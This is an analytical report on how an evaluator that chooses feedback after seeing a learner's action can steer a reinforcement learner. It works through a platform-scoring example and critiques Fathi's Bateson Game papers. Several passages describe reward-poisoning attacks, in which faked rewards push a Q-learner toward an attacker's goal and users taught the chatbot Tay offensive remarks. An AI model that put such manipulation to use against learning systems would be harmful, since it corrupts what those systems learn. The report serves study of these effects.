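# How an evaluator can steer a reinforcement learner by choosing feedback after seeing its actions

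## What is the situation, and what does the learner learn?

In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that have brought high rewards. The learner may be a computer program, though psychologists and economists use the same models for animals and people. In the textbook version, the rewards come from an environment, such as a slot machine with fixed odds, and nobody chooses them. The learner only has to find out the odds.

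In practice, a learner's feedback is often chosen by another party, called the evaluator here. For example, a manager settles a bonus after seeing the year's work, and a platform scores a video after its maker has uploaded it. The evaluator has its own payoff and sees the action before choosing the feedback, so it can choose feedback for its effect on what the learner does next. The rest of this report examines how far an evaluator can steer a learner in this way and how much it must know about the learner to do so.

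### Where the question comes from

Economists encountered this problem in subjective performance evaluation, where pay depends on a superior's judgement of the work rather than on measured output. The superior sees the work first and can then bias the judgement to suit the firm.

Security researchers came to this situation by asking how an adversary might corrupt a program that learns. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, studied the effects of falsifying the cost figures that reach a learning controller, using a water reservoir as their example. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, observed that ordinary users can be the attackers, because they can fake the clicks that recommender systems learn from and the signs of pleasure or anger that chatbots learn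 from. Their real-world example is Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make misogynistic and racist remarks shortly after its release.

The same arrangement can be benign. In TAMER, a framework for training programs by hand, a person watches the program act and answers yes or no to each action, which the program receives as an extra reward. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the trainer needs to be able to judge the result but doesn't need to know how to do the task. Zhang and colleagues note that their methods would work for teaching as well as for attacks.

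The most direct treatment comes from Kevin Fathi, an independent researcher who started from Gregory Bateson's idea of the "double bind", in which a person receives contradictory demands, suffers whichever one she obeys, and suffers again if she asks which one holds. *The Bateson Game* (Fathi, 2025) models this as a game about which rules apply. *The Mechanism of Manipulation* (Fathi, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, generalises it to any evaluator who picks the scoring after seeing the action. Fathi calls the two parties the Sender and the Receiver, while security researchers call them the attacker and the victim. This report uses "evaluator" and "learner" for both pairs.

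### The order of play

In each round, the learner picks an action. The evaluator sees the action and picks a frame, which is one of its available ways of scoring that action. The frame determines two numbers, the learner's feedback and the evaluator's payoff. The learner then updates its estimate for the action it took.

The evaluator influences the learner by changing the consequences of the learner's actions. Most economic models of influence instead hold those consequences fixed and study what one party tells another before the other acts (signals, advice, advertising). The evaluator need not say anything in advance or be believed. It also doesn't have to guess what the learner will do in the current round, because it sees the action before choosing feedback. This gives it an advantage over the strategic player in *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024), where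 both sides move at the same time and the strategic player knows only how likely each of the learner's actions is.

The running example is platform scoring, one of the applications Fathi lists, with numbers invented for this reference. Each day, a creator decides whether to post. Not posting is worth 0.7 to the creator, who can use the time for other things. The platform cannot control this outside option. After a post, the platform chooses one of three frames.

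| Frame | Creator receives | Platform receives |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 0 | 5 |
| Neutral | 0.4 | 4 |
| Generous | 1 | 0 |

The platform has nothing to score and earns nothing on days when the creator doesn't post. Once the creator posts, the platform always earns the most that day by using the harsh frame. But the creator gets more from posting than from staying away only under the generous frame, which earns the platform nothing.

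### How a learned value moves

The learner keeps one number for each action, its running estimate of the feedback that the action brings. This is the learned value, written Q, and it has nothing to do with moral value. When feedback r arrives, the learner replaces the old number with a corrected one:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the feedback received minus the feedback expected. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner adds to its estimate. Suppose the creator's learned value of posting is 0.8 and α is 0.1. A generous score raises it to 0.82, a neutral one lowers it to 0.76, and a harsh one lowers it to 0.72. Actions the learner did not take keep their values. In the example, the creator knows that the outside option is worth 0.7, so the value of posting is the only one learned.

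This form is for a learner that faces the same situation every time, called a bandit problem after the slot machine. Full Q-learning, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues attack, also covers actions that lead from one situation to another. In that case, the learner adds to r the learned value of the best action in the next situation, scaled down by a discount factor γ. Fathi uses the single-situation form, as do Arslantas and colleagues.

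The effect of a new score on Q depends on how α changes over time. If the learner uses α = 1/n for the nth post, Q is the average of all the scores so far, so a new score changes it less as n grows. At the hundredth post, a harsh score lowers a learned value of 0.8 by only 0.008.

With a constant step size, old scores lose weight over time instead. A score from k posts ago has weight α(1 − α)^k, so for α = 0.1 the latest score has weight 0.1 and the score from ten posts earlier about 0.035. After fifty posts, the starting value accounts for about half a percent of the estimate. The estimate never quite settles, because recent scores keep moving it. Designers often accept this so that the learner can adapt when its environment changes. But an evaluator can also shift the estimate as easily at the thousandth post as at the tenth.

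Theorems about where the estimates end up usually assume that the step sizes shrink and meet two conditions from stochastic approximation, the theory of correcting estimates step by step from noisy observations. Zhang and colleagues also adopt these conditions. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learner can correct any starting guess, however bad. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that random noise eventually averages out. The sequence 1/n meets both conditions, but a constant α fails the second.

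If the scores for posting keep coming from one fixed distribution, the learned value approaches the average of that distribution, or hovers around it if the step size is constant. The learner acquires only this average, so Q contains no information about which frames the platform had available or why it chose the one it did. For example, a creator who always gets a neutral score ends up with a learned value of 0.4, and so does a creator who gets a generous score on 40 percent of posts and a harsh one on the rest, although the platform earns 4 per post from the first creator and 3 from the second.

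### From values to choices

A greedy learner always takes the action with the highest learned value, and it updates only the value of the action it takes. Suppose the creator's learned value for posting starts at 0.8 and the creator receives two harsh scores in a row. With α = 0.1, the value drops to 0.72 and then to 0.648, which is below 0.7, so the greedy creator stops posting. The creator then receives no more scores, so the value stays at 0.648 even if the platform becomes more generous.

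Real algorithms usually avoid this by exploring. The learner in Zhang and colleagues' model is greedy most of the time but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Arslantas and colleagues use softmax choice, in which the probability of an action a is

exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all actions b and τ sets how strongly the learner favours the better-valued ones. A softmax learner never drops an action altogether. With τ = 0.1, the creator posts on about 73 percent of days when the learned value is 0.8 and on about 37 percent when it is 0.648. The platform loses posts but keeps getting chances to change the creator's mind.

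The two rules also differ at a tie. When the learned value of posting is exactly 0.7, a softmax creator posts on half of all days, while for a greedy creator the model needs a further rule to break the tie. Ties are much more important in Fathi's model than in most models of learning, because *The Mechanism of Manipulation* analyses a regime where the evaluator holds the learned value of taking part exactly at the value of the outside option while the learner still takes part some of the time.

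### What the evaluator's choice may depend on

Under a fixed feedback rule, the same action in the same situation always draws feedback from the same distribution, regardless of the date or the learner's current estimates. The rule can involve chance. "Score every post neutrally" is a fixed rule, and so is "toss a coin after each post and score it generously on heads, harshly on tails".

Under a learner-tracking rule, the feedback also depends on the learner's current estimates, as in "score generously if the creator's learned value has fallen below 0.7, and harshly otherwise". Writers on reward poisoning, which means altering a reward before the learner sees it, call fixed rules "non-adaptive" and learner-tracking rules "adaptive". Some rules are neither fixed nor learner-tracking, such as a platform's timetable of scoring everybody generously for the first month and harshly afterwards.

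To track the learned values, the evaluator needs more information. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can read the values directly. The strategic player in Arslantas and colleagues' model cannot, but it knows the learner's algorithm, starting values and payoffs, and it sees every action, so it can compute the same values by running a copy of the update. An actual platform knows its own scores and the creator's posts, and would have to guess the rest. A wrong guess about the starting value does little harm, because under a constant step size the error shrinks with every post, but the error from a wrong guess about the step size does not shrink in this way.

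Authors use the word "stationary" in two senses. A stationary strategy can be a fixed feedback rule, as just defined, or a rule that does not change over time but may take the learner's estimates as an input. The rule about the 0.7 threshold is stationary only in the second sense. *Strategizing against Q-learners* uses both senses within about a page. Its naive learners behave as if their opponents followed "some stationary strategy", meaning one that ignores the learners, while its sophisticated opponents follow a "Markov stationary strategy", which maps the learners' current estimates to an action. The attack policies of Zhang and colleagues are also stationary in the second sense, since each is a single unchanging function that takes the learner's table of values as an input. Fathi's central theorem concerns what a "stationary" evaluator can achieve, so a reader who takes the word in the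 wrong sense will misjudge how much the evaluator has to know.

### Real payoffs and misreported ones

The literature treats two situations as one, though they call for different judgements. In the first, the feedback is the learner's payoff, as with a bonus or a platform score that determines a creator's income from a post. In the second, the learner has a payoff separate from the feedback, and the feedback misstates it.

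Reward poisoning is the clear case of misreporting. The environment produces a reward r, the attacker changes it to r + δ, and the learner updates on the altered reward. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a row of five positions, where every move earns a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The best policy is to keep moving right. Their attacker wants the learner to move left and bump into the wall whenever it is at the left-hand end. If the attack succeeds, the environment's reward for each bump is still −0.1, but the learner's values rank the bump above the step towards the goal.

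The number a learner receives can differ from the payoff that counts whatever the evaluator's motive. Reward shaping, for example, adds a helper signal to a task's reward so that a program learns faster. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, in the classical setting, the original objective remains the standard of success and fixed signals of a certain form provably leave the best policy unchanged. A well-meaning teacher keeps to these limits, which an attacker has no reason to follow.

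Suppose we change the example so that each post earns the creator 0.9 in sales, but the platform's dashboard reports 0.4. The learned value Q falls towards 0.4, and the creator mistakenly gives up something worth more than the outside option. Accurate sales records would reveal the mistake. Now suppose instead that the platform pays the creator 0.4 per post. A creator who stops posting has made no mistake, because there is no hidden reward. Q is not wrong about what those posts paid, but it can still mislead the creator about the future, because it summarises past scores and the platform may change what it pays. The two situations also need different measures of harm. Regret is the extra amount the learner would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight, and it has to count the hidden reward in the first situation and the feedback itself in the second.

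Arslantas and colleagues study real payoffs, and point out that the rules of the underlying game then limit what one player can do to another. Fathi's frames also set real payoffs by his definition, but not all of his applications clearly fit it. Performance reviews and platform scores can themselves be payoffs. He also includes preference labelling, in which people mark which of two answers from a language model is better. Such a label is normally a report about the answers, and it may be false. In the running example the score is the payoff, so a creator whose post the platform scores harshly gets 0 for it and receives nothing else that day.

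## How does feedback chosen after the action change what the learner values?

Suppose the creator in the running example can post essays or short clips. The platform can use any of its three frames on either kind of post, and a sponsor pays the platform an extra 6 for every clip. The creator starts with a learned value of 0.9 for essays and 0.75 for clips, while staying away is still worth 0.7. The creator is greedy and α is 0.1. The platform wants clips, so it scores essays harshly and clips generously.

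| Day | Creator posts | Score | Value of essays afterwards | Value of clips afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essay | 0 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Essay | 0 | 0.729 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Clip | 1 | 0.729 | 0.775 |
| 4 | Clip | 1 | 0.729 | 0.798 |
| 5 | Clip | 1 | 0.729 | 0.818 |

The platform reverses the creator's preference for essays without asking for clips. After two harsh scores, the creator values essays less than clips and switches to clips on the third day. Each generous score then widens the gap, while the value of essays stays at 0.729 because the creator no longer posts any.

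### Setting each value separately

The platform can do this because each update changes the value of only one action, and the platform knows which action that is when it picks the score.

Let r(a, f) be the feedback for action a under frame f. An evaluator that has to pick its frame before seeing the action uses one set of probabilities p(f) for all actions, so the average feedback for action a is

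m(a) = Σ p(f) r(a, f).

An evaluator that sees the action first can use a different set of probabilities for each action:

m(a) = Σ pₐ(f) r(a, f).

The evaluator can therefore set an action's average feedback, m(a), anywhere between the lowest and highest feedback available for that action, independently of the other actions. The platform can choose separate averages for essays and clips, each anywhere from 0 to 1. If it had to pick a frame before knowing what the creator would post, essays and clips would earn the same average, because each frame treats them alike. Their learned values would converge, and the platform could not create a lasting preference for either.

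However, the evaluator can change the value of an action only if the learner takes it. If clips had started at 0.65, a third harsh score would have lowered the value of essays from 0.729 to 0.656, below the outside option, and the greedy creator would have stopped posting. The platform would then never have had a clip to reward unless the creator explored.

### How this differs from persuasion and cheap talk

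Bayesian persuasion and cheap talk are standard models of influence through messages sent before the action, with payoffs held fixed. In Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule linking its messages to facts that only it will see. In cheap talk, the sender makes no commitment and can send any message, and the message itself does not directly affect payoffs.

For comparison, suppose that readers rather than the platform determine what a post earns. A post earns 1 on 40 percent of days and 0 on the rest. Each morning the platform knows which kind of day it is, but the creator doesn't. Without information, the creator expects 0.4 from posting and stays away. Under Bayesian persuasion, the platform could commit to announcing a good day on every good day and on two in seven bad days. The creator would then hear the announcement on 57 percent of days, and 70 percent of those would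 be good. The creator would therefore expect 0.7 from posting after an announcement, which is just enough to make them post. Under cheap talk, a platform that wants posts every day would announce a good day every morning, so the creator would have no reason to believe it.

Even with commitment, the platform cannot get posts on more than 57 percent of days, because it has a limited number of good days to announce. If it sets the score after the post, it can make any day a good one at its own expense, so it could keep the creator posting every day.

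In *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024), the sender can leave the receiver unsure which of several messaging rules is in use. This can benefit the sender if the receiver dislikes unknown odds, but never if the receiver has only two actions. A platform would therefore gain nothing from this ambiguity when its creator only decides whether to post, but scoring after the action still works in that case. In *Strategic communication of narratives* (2024), the sender uses cheap talk to tell the receiver which model of the data is true, and how much the sender reveals depends on the conflict of interest between them. Conflict of interest doesn't weaken a score in the same way, because a harsh score can still give the creator 0 even if the creator completely distrusts the platform.

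The one advantage of messages is that they can get someone to try an action for the first time. When clips start at 0.65, a believable promise of good scores for clips could have led the learner to try them, which scoring alone could not do.

### A limit on how little the evaluator can pay

The evaluator has great freedom over single scores but much less over the long-run average. Let Q₁ be the learned value of posting before the first post, Q₂ the value before the second, and so on, with scores r₁, r₂ and so on. The update can be written as

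Qₙ₊₁ − Qₙ = α(rₙ − Qₙ).

Add this up over N posts. On the left, all the intermediate values cancel and leave the last value minus the first. Dividing by αN and rearranging gives

average score = average learned value + (last value − first value)/(αN).

The final term shrinks as the number of posts, N, grows. The scores and learned values in the example all lie between 0 and 1, so the term is at most 1/(αN) in size. For α = 0.1 and a thousand posts, the bound is 0.01.

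The derivation holds whether the platform picks its scores at random, follows a timetable or reacts to the creator's estimates. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind for predictors that correct themselves with a constant step size. With squared-error loss, the predictor's correction is the same as the update for Q, and its average prediction approaches the average outcome for any bounded sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary picked.

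A predictor can be right on average and still predict individual outcomes poorly. Angelopoulos and colleagues ran a predictor with a step size of 0.2 on random numbers. Its average error went to zero, but its squared errors stayed larger than those of the best constant guess. Similarly, a creator's learned value can match the average score even if it is too high before every harsh score and too low before every generous one.

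If the creator posts only while the learned value is at least 0.7, the average learned value over those posts is also at least 0.7. The average score must then be at least 0.7, apart from the vanishing term, so the platform cannot keep the creator posting for an average score below the value of the outside option.

The platform can take only a limited amount from the creator, and only once. If the creator's learned value of posting starts at 0.8, it can be no lower than 0.63 when the creator stops, because a harsh score takes a creator at exactly 0.7 down to 0.63. The creator's total loss compared with staying away is therefore at most (0.8 − 0.63)/0.1 = 1.7, however many posts there are. Two harsh scores in a row account for 1.4 of this. A slower learner can lose more. With α = 0.01 the limit is 10.7, because the creator takes longer to notice that posting has become worse than staying away.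 The platform could also raise the learned value first and exploit it later, but raising it by 0.1 at α = 0.1 requires scores that exceed the creator's expectations by a total of 1.

With the step size 1/n, the learned value is the average of all scores so far. A creator who stops when that average falls below 0.7 can lose at most 0.7 in total, which is an even tighter limit.

The limit depends on the creator leaving when the value is too low. A softmax creator with τ = 0.5 who gets only neutral scores learns a value of 0.4 and still posts on about 35 percent of days, earning 0.4 each time instead of 0.7. The limit also fails if payments are misreported, because the identity applies to the number the learner receives. If the dashboard overstates every payment by 0.3, a creator can see an average of 0.7 and stay while actually earning 0.4.

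### The Bateson Game

A platform that simply took its best frame each day would score every post harshly. From the greedy creator who starts at 0.8 and can only post or stay away, it would earn 10 over two posts and nothing afterwards. Fathi studies this kind of short-sighted evaluator in *The Bateson Game*, where a frame is a set of rules that determines what every action pays. The learner can Obey, Disobey or Question, which means asking which frame applies. Three axioms define the game:

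1. The frames demand different behaviour. For any ordinary action, there is another that pays the learner less in one frame and more in a different one.
2. Asking carries a penalty. In every frame, Question pays the learner no more than the best ordinary action does.
3. The evaluator can gain from a misunderstanding. Some action is the learner's best choice if one frame applies and suits the evaluator best when another does.

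Fathi first analyses a single round in which chance picks the frame, the evaluator sees it and sends a message, and the learner then acts. He proves that the evaluator cannot credibly announce the frame in equilibrium, because by the third axiom it would sometimes gain by announcing the wrong one. This argument works for two frames and two ordinary actions. He also claims that a learner never asks in equilibrium if asking is strictly worse than the best ordinary action in every frame, but his proof fails because a learner who doesn't know the frame cannot be sure of picking that action. Suppose two frames are equally likely, the right action is worth 10, the wrong one −10 and asking 5. Obeying and disobeying are then each worth 0 on average, so the learner should ask. If the evaluator sends the same message in both frames, this is an equilibrium in which the learner always asks.

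Fathi then considers repeated play in which the evaluator now picks the frame after seeing the action, always choosing the one that benefits it most in that round. The learner assigns a probability to each frame, updates these probabilities in response to prediction errors, and chooses actions by softmax. Fathi's main theorem is that the learner ends up in one of two "pathological" states. In a certainty trap, the learner's belief settles because the evaluator's choices confirm it. In an ambiguity trap, the belief never settles because the best frame for the evaluator is always different from the one the learner believes in.

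The proof doesn't specify an update rule, although whether the learner's beliefs settle depends on that rule. It also assumes, based on the first axiom, that an unexpected frame always gives the learner less reward than it expected. But that axiom only compares two actions within a frame, so it doesn't rule out an unexpected frame that gives a higher reward for every action.

Fathi illustrates each trap with a simulation. In the certainty-trap simulation, the evaluator gets a higher reward from Frame 2 than from Frame 1 whatever the learner does (10 instead of 1 if the learner obeys, and 1 instead of 0 if it disobeys), so the evaluator always picks Frame 2. The learner soon becomes certain of Frame 2 and always disobeys, which is its best action in that frame. The learner gets 10 a round and the evaluator gets 1.

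In the ambiguity-trap simulation, the learner receives +10 for obeying under Frame 1 or disobeying under Frame 2, and −10 otherwise. The evaluator receives +10 whenever the learner's action doesn't fit the frame, so it picks Frame 2 after the learner obeys and Frame 1 after the learner disobeys. As a result, the learner receives −10 and the evaluator +10 in each round. The learner's belief swings back and forth throughout the run, and the learner obeys about as often as it disobeys.

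### Is the certainty trap a trap?

The learner in the certainty-trap simulation believes that Frame 2 applies, which is true in every round, and it earns the most that Frame 2 offers. Even so, in his published reply to the referees of *The Bateson Game*, Fathi describes the learner as reaching a "stable but incorrect certainty".

Fathi acknowledges that the two sides' combined payoff of 11 is the highest possible. He says the harm is a "loss of agency", because the evaluator's incentives determine what the learner ends up doing and the learner stops exploring. This description is too broad to identify manipulation, since a slot machine that always paid 10 on one arm would also determine what a learner ends up doing and give it no reason to explore further.

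Taking the best frame each round is a poor way for the evaluator to steer the learner. It earns 1 a round, when it could earn 10 if the learner obeyed. Suppose a wrong action gives the learner −10 in this simulation too. The evaluator could then answer every Disobey with Frame 1, which gives the evaluator nothing but lowers the learned value of disobeying to −10. It could answer Obey with Frame 2 nine times in ten and Frame 1 otherwise. The learner's average reward for obeying would then be −8, so a learner that valued actions and had no better option would mostly obey, and the evaluator would earn about 9.1 for each Obey.

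A learner can keep a harmful mistake while its prediction errors are zero, but only if the mistake is about an action it doesn't take. In the example with essays and clips, the creator's value for essays stays at 0.729 even if the platform later starts to score essays generously, because clips still get the scores the creator expects and it has no reason to try essays again. Fathi's simulation contains no such mistake.

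### Would a learner that values actions oscillate?

The swings in the ambiguity-trap simulation happen because the learner tries to match a frame it assumes is already set, and never considers that the frame depends on its own action. Suppose it gives Frame 1 a probability of 0.9, so it expects a reward of 8 from obeying. It obeys, the evaluator picks Frame 2, and the learner gets −10, which it takes as evidence for Frame 2. After enough of these penalties, it expects disobeying to be rewarded. It disobeys and gets −10 again, because the evaluator has now picked Frame 1.

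A learner that keeps a value for each action would not have this problem. The reward is always −10 for both Obey and Disobey. If both learned values start at 0 and α is 0.1, an action's value is −6.5 after ten tries and −9.95 after fifty. As the values settle near −10, the prediction errors vanish. By Fathi's criterion, this would be closer to a certainty trap, even though the evaluator's incentives are the same. The type of trap therefore depends on the learner as well as the evaluator.

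The learner's actions would look much the same in either case. A softmax learner with two equal values picks each action half the time, so an even split between obeying and disobeying can come from a learner that has learned its situation perfectly. Fathi's example of an error-correcting update is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning in psychology. In its usual form, that rule is the update for Q and tracks values rather than beliefs about frames. An evaluator could still make a value learner's estimates swing, but only by deliberately alternating runs of good and bad feedback.

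The exploitation is still harmful, since a payoff of −10 a round is just as bad for a learner that expects it. The evaluator can hold the payoff at −10 for both obeying and disobeying only because it picks the frame after seeing the action. If it had to pick first, using Frame 1 with probability p, the average payoff would be 10(2p − 1) for obeying and −10(2p − 1) for disobeying, so one of the two would always average at least 0.

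The learner also has to be unable to leave. By the average-feedback identity, a learner willing to take an outside option better than −10 would not stay for −10 a round. Question might be such an option. The second axiom only requires Question to be no better than the best ordinary action, which gives 10 in either frame, so Question could give −5 and still satisfy the axiom. A learner that values actions would then come to prefer Question, because the values of both alternatives end up at −10.

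### What the referees asked

One referee of *The Bateson Game* asked why a learner that observes its payoffs cannot work out the frame. Fathi replied that the learner doesn't know the full table of payoffs and only adjusts its beliefs when surprised. This is hard to reconcile with a learner that plays the best response to the frame it believes in, because it needs to know the payoff of each action in that frame. But working out the frame would not help much anyway, because it would only tell the learner which frame applied in the last round. The evaluator picks the next frame after the next action, so the learner needs to discover the evaluator's rule for picking frames.

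The same problem affects Fathi's answer to another referee, who asked what would happen without the penalty for asking. Fathi said the learner would ask in the first round and the trap would disappear. This makes sense if the frame has already been chosen at random. In the repeated game, however, the evaluator has not yet chosen the frame for the learner's next action, so it could answer honestly about the current round and still choose any frame for the next action.

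The referee who raised the point about payoffs preferred "incomplete learning", but Fathi kept "oscillation" because the belief in his new simulation swings so visibly. Neither term fits a learner that values actions.

The referee reports give little independent support for the theorem about the two traps. Fathi added the theorem and the two simulations during revision, and the last published report is on a version without simulations. No published report covers the final form of the theorem or the simulations.

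Fathi's later work, *The Mechanism of Manipulation*, avoids both of the main difficulties. Its learner assigns values to actions instead of holding beliefs about frames, and its evaluator mixes frames according to a plan instead of choosing the best one each round. The paper also redefines "certainty trap" to mean keeping the learned value of taking part equal to that of the outside option. By the average-feedback identity, a creator in this trap earns 0.7 per post in the long run, the same as from staying away.

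## When is a fixed feedback rule enough?

A platform can hold the learned value of posting at 0.7 without watching the creator's estimates. After each post, it tosses a fair coin and gives the neutral score of 0.4 on heads and the generous score of 1 on tails. The average score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7, so the learned value drifts towards 0.7 from wherever it starts. To design this fixed rule, the platform needs to know only its own scores and the value of the outside option.

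### The convex-hull condition

In the central theorem of *The Mechanism of Manipulation*, Fathi shows that a stationary evaluator, which uses a fixed feedback rule, can hold a learned value at a target q if and only if q lies in the closed convex hull of the feedback its frames can produce. The convex hull of a set of numbers contains every weighted average of them.

The preprint is unreviewed, but a reader can check by hand the condition, the choice of mixture and the two-frame result below. The general theorems on switching costs, changing constraints and shared features are claims from Fathi's abstract, and the worked examples here test them only in simple cases.

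If q is a weighted average of the frames' feedback, the evaluator can choose each frame with probability equal to its weight. The expected prediction error at a learned value Q is then q − Q. This is positive when Q is below q and negative when Q is above it, so Q tends to return to q after a disturbance. Whether Q settles at q or keeps fluctuating around it depends on the step size. Fathi proves convergence using a standard result from stochastic approximation.

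Conversely, if all scores lie between 0 and 1, no rule can hold a learned value outside that range. Each update moves the value towards the latest score, so a value above 1 falls and a value below 0 rises. The same limit applies to rules that track the learner, so watching the learner does not give the evaluator any further targets.

With a single learned value, the condition therefore means only that the target lies between the lowest and highest feedback. The platform can reach any value from 0 to 1. If it lost the generous frame, its highest score would be 0.4, so it could not hold the creator at 0.7.

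The word "closed" matters only when there are infinitely many frames. Suppose the platform could give any score below 1 but never 1. Every fixed rule would then average less than 1, although 1 belongs to the closed hull. A learner-tracking rule could still bring the value arbitrarily close to 1, for example by always scoring halfway between the current value and 1. In this unusual case the theorem holds only if "stationary" includes rules that take the learner's estimates as input.

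The condition is more restrictive when the evaluator wants to hold several values at once. Suppose the creator learns separate values for essays and clips, and the platform has one frame that gives essays 1 and clips 0 and another that does the reverse. If the platform can use a different mixture of frames for each kind of post, it can hold both values at 0.7. If a regulator makes it draw the frame from the same lottery for all posts, the two average scores must add up to 1, because the scores in each frame do. The pair (0.7, 0.7) adds up to 1.4, so it lies outside the hull, even though the platform could hold either value at 0.7 on its own.

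### Choosing the mixture

Many mixtures have the same average, and the evaluator will want the one that pays it most. Let r(f) be the learner's feedback under frame f, u(f) the evaluator's payoff and p(f) the probability of using f. The evaluator's problem is to

maximise Σ p(f) u(f)

subject to Σ p(f) r(f) = q, Σ p(f) = 1 and p(f) ≥ 0.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities. Fathi proves that some optimal solution uses at most two frames.

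The platform can earn more without changing the creator's average score by replacing a mix of harsh and generous scores with neutral ones. Suppose it starts with 15 percent harsh, 25 percent neutral and 60 percent generous scores, which average 0.7 and earn it 1.75 per post. A neutral score gives the creator 0.4, the same average as a mix of 60 percent harsh and 40 percent generous scores, but it earns the platform 4, while the mix earns 3 on average. The platform should therefore replace harsh and generous scores in that ratio with neutral ones until no harsh scores remain. This leaves it with half neutral and half generous scores and a payoff of 2 per post.

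With any three frames, the evaluator can shift probability in this way without changing the average feedback. Its payoff changes at a constant rate as it does so, so it can keep shifting in a direction that does not lower the payoff until one of the frames has zero probability.

Let V(q) be the most the platform can earn per post when the average score is q. When q is between 0.4 and 1, the best mixture contains neutral and generous scores, and V(q) = (20/3)(1 − q). When q is below 0.4, the best mixture contains harsh and neutral scores, and V(q) = 5 − 2.5q.

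No other rule that holds the value at q can earn more than V(q) per post in the long run. The average-feedback identity requires the scores to average q over time, so the long-run shares of the frames form a mixture that satisfies the constraints. A platform that only wants to hold the value at q therefore gains nothing by tracking the creator.

Each additional active linear constraint can force the evaluator to use one more frame. For example, if a regulator limited neutral scores to 25 percent of posts, the three-frame mixture above would become the best way to average 0.7. Fathi bounds the number of frames by the number of linearly independent active constraints (the rank of their matrix).

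Jehiel and Satpathy (2024) found a similar pattern in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, using a model of an online shop. The consumer chooses by softmax among the platform's own brand, a competitor and shopping elsewhere, and learns a single value for the platform's brand although its products differ in quality. The platform can influence which experiences enter the brand's average by hiding the competitor when certain products come up, but it cannot change what a product is worth to the consumer.

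If consumers are very sensitive to differences in value, brand sales can last only if the products consumers buy are worth at least as much, on average, as shopping elsewhere. The platform should sell all the products that meet this standard. It should then add worse ones, starting with those that bring the most profit per unit of bad experience, until the average falls to the value of shopping elsewhere. Because there is only one such constraint, the platform has to randomise for at most one product.

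### How a partial ban can hurt the learner

If a regulator bans neutral scores, the platform can still hold the learned value at 0.7 by scoring 30 percent of posts harshly and 70 percent generously.

| Neutral scores | Harsh | Neutral | Generous | Platform earns per post | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 0.09 |
| At most 25% | 15% | 25% | 60% | 1.75 | 0.15 |
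| Banned | 30% | 0% | 70% | 1.50 | 0.21 |

The creator's average score is 0.7 in every row. The ban reduces the platform's payoff by a quarter but more than doubles the variance of the creator's score, so a creator who dislikes risk is worse off. For example, if a score of r is worth √r to the creator, the mixture without the ban is as good as a guaranteed score of 0.67, while the mixture with the ban is as good as a guaranteed 0.49.

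Fathi proves a general version of this result, in which a regulator removes intermediate frames and leaves the extreme ones. The harm depends on a mismatch in the learner, which suffers from risk but learns only the average score. Suppose instead that the creator learned the average of √r and compared it with √0.7, the value of a certain 0.7. The platform would then have to compensate the creator for the extra risk by raising the share of posts that get generous scores from 56 percent before the ban to 84 percent afterwards, and its payoff would fall from 1.78 to 0.82. The creator would be exactly as well off as with the outside option both before and after the ban, so the ban would not harm the creator.

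The result also depends on what the banned frame was worth to the platform. If neutral scores earned the platform less than 3, it would already prefer to mix harsh and generous scores, so banning neutral scores would change nothing. In the original example, banning the harsh frame would also have no effect, because the platform does not use it at a target of 0.7. If the regulator banned both harsh and neutral scores, the creator would receive 1 for every post, but the platform would earn nothing and might close.

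Jehiel and Satpathy reach a similar conclusion about limits on how often a platform may promote its own brand. Under such a cap, the platform can move promotions from good products to worse ones with higher margins. In one of their examples, under any cap above zero, nearly optimal policies leave consumers worse off than they would be with no promotion, although the loss approaches zero as the cap does.

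### Is exact indifference the best target?

Exact indifference is the target in Fathi's certainty trap. It appeals to the evaluator because it looks like the lowest value at which the learner still takes part, but whether it works depends on how the learner chooses.

The coin-toss rule fails against a greedy creator who never explores. If the creator's value is 0.7 and α is 0.1, a single neutral score lowers it to 0.67 and the creator leaves permanently. Aiming for a higher value only delays this, because seven neutral scores in a row bring even a value of 1 below 0.7. A fair coin takes 254 tosses on average to produce such a run. With a constant step size, the only fixed rule that is sure to keep this creator is to score every post generously, which earns the platform nothing.

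A rule that tracks the creator's learned value does much better. The platform scores neutrally whenever doing so would leave that value at 0.7 or above, and generously otherwise. Starting from 0.7, this settles into a repeating pattern of eleven scores, six generous and five neutral. The value never falls below 0.7, the creator posts every day, and the platform earns about 1.82 per post. A platform that knows the step size can follow the same pattern on a fixed schedule without checking the creator's values, so the advantage over the coin comes from avoiding unlucky runs.

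A softmax creator keeps posting some of the time at any value, so the platform has to weigh the payoff from each post against the number of posts. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies the same kind of choice in Bayesian persuasion, where a receiver's probability of acting depends only on the difference in expected utility between its two actions. For the creator, the probability of posting at a learned value of q is

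P(q) = 1 / (1 + exp((0.7 − q)/τ)).

If the value stays at q, the platform's average daily payoff is P(q) V(q). For τ = 0.1 and q = 0.7, the creator posts on half of all days and the platform earns 2 per post, so the daily payoff is 1.00. For q between 0.4 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − P(q))(1 − q) = τ.

For τ = 0.1, the solution is q ≈ 0.744. The creator then posts on 61 percent of days and the platform earns 1.71 per post, so the platform's daily payoff is about 1.04. The creator does a little better than with the outside option.

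| τ | Best target | Days with a post | Platform earns per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.765 | 79% | 1.23 |
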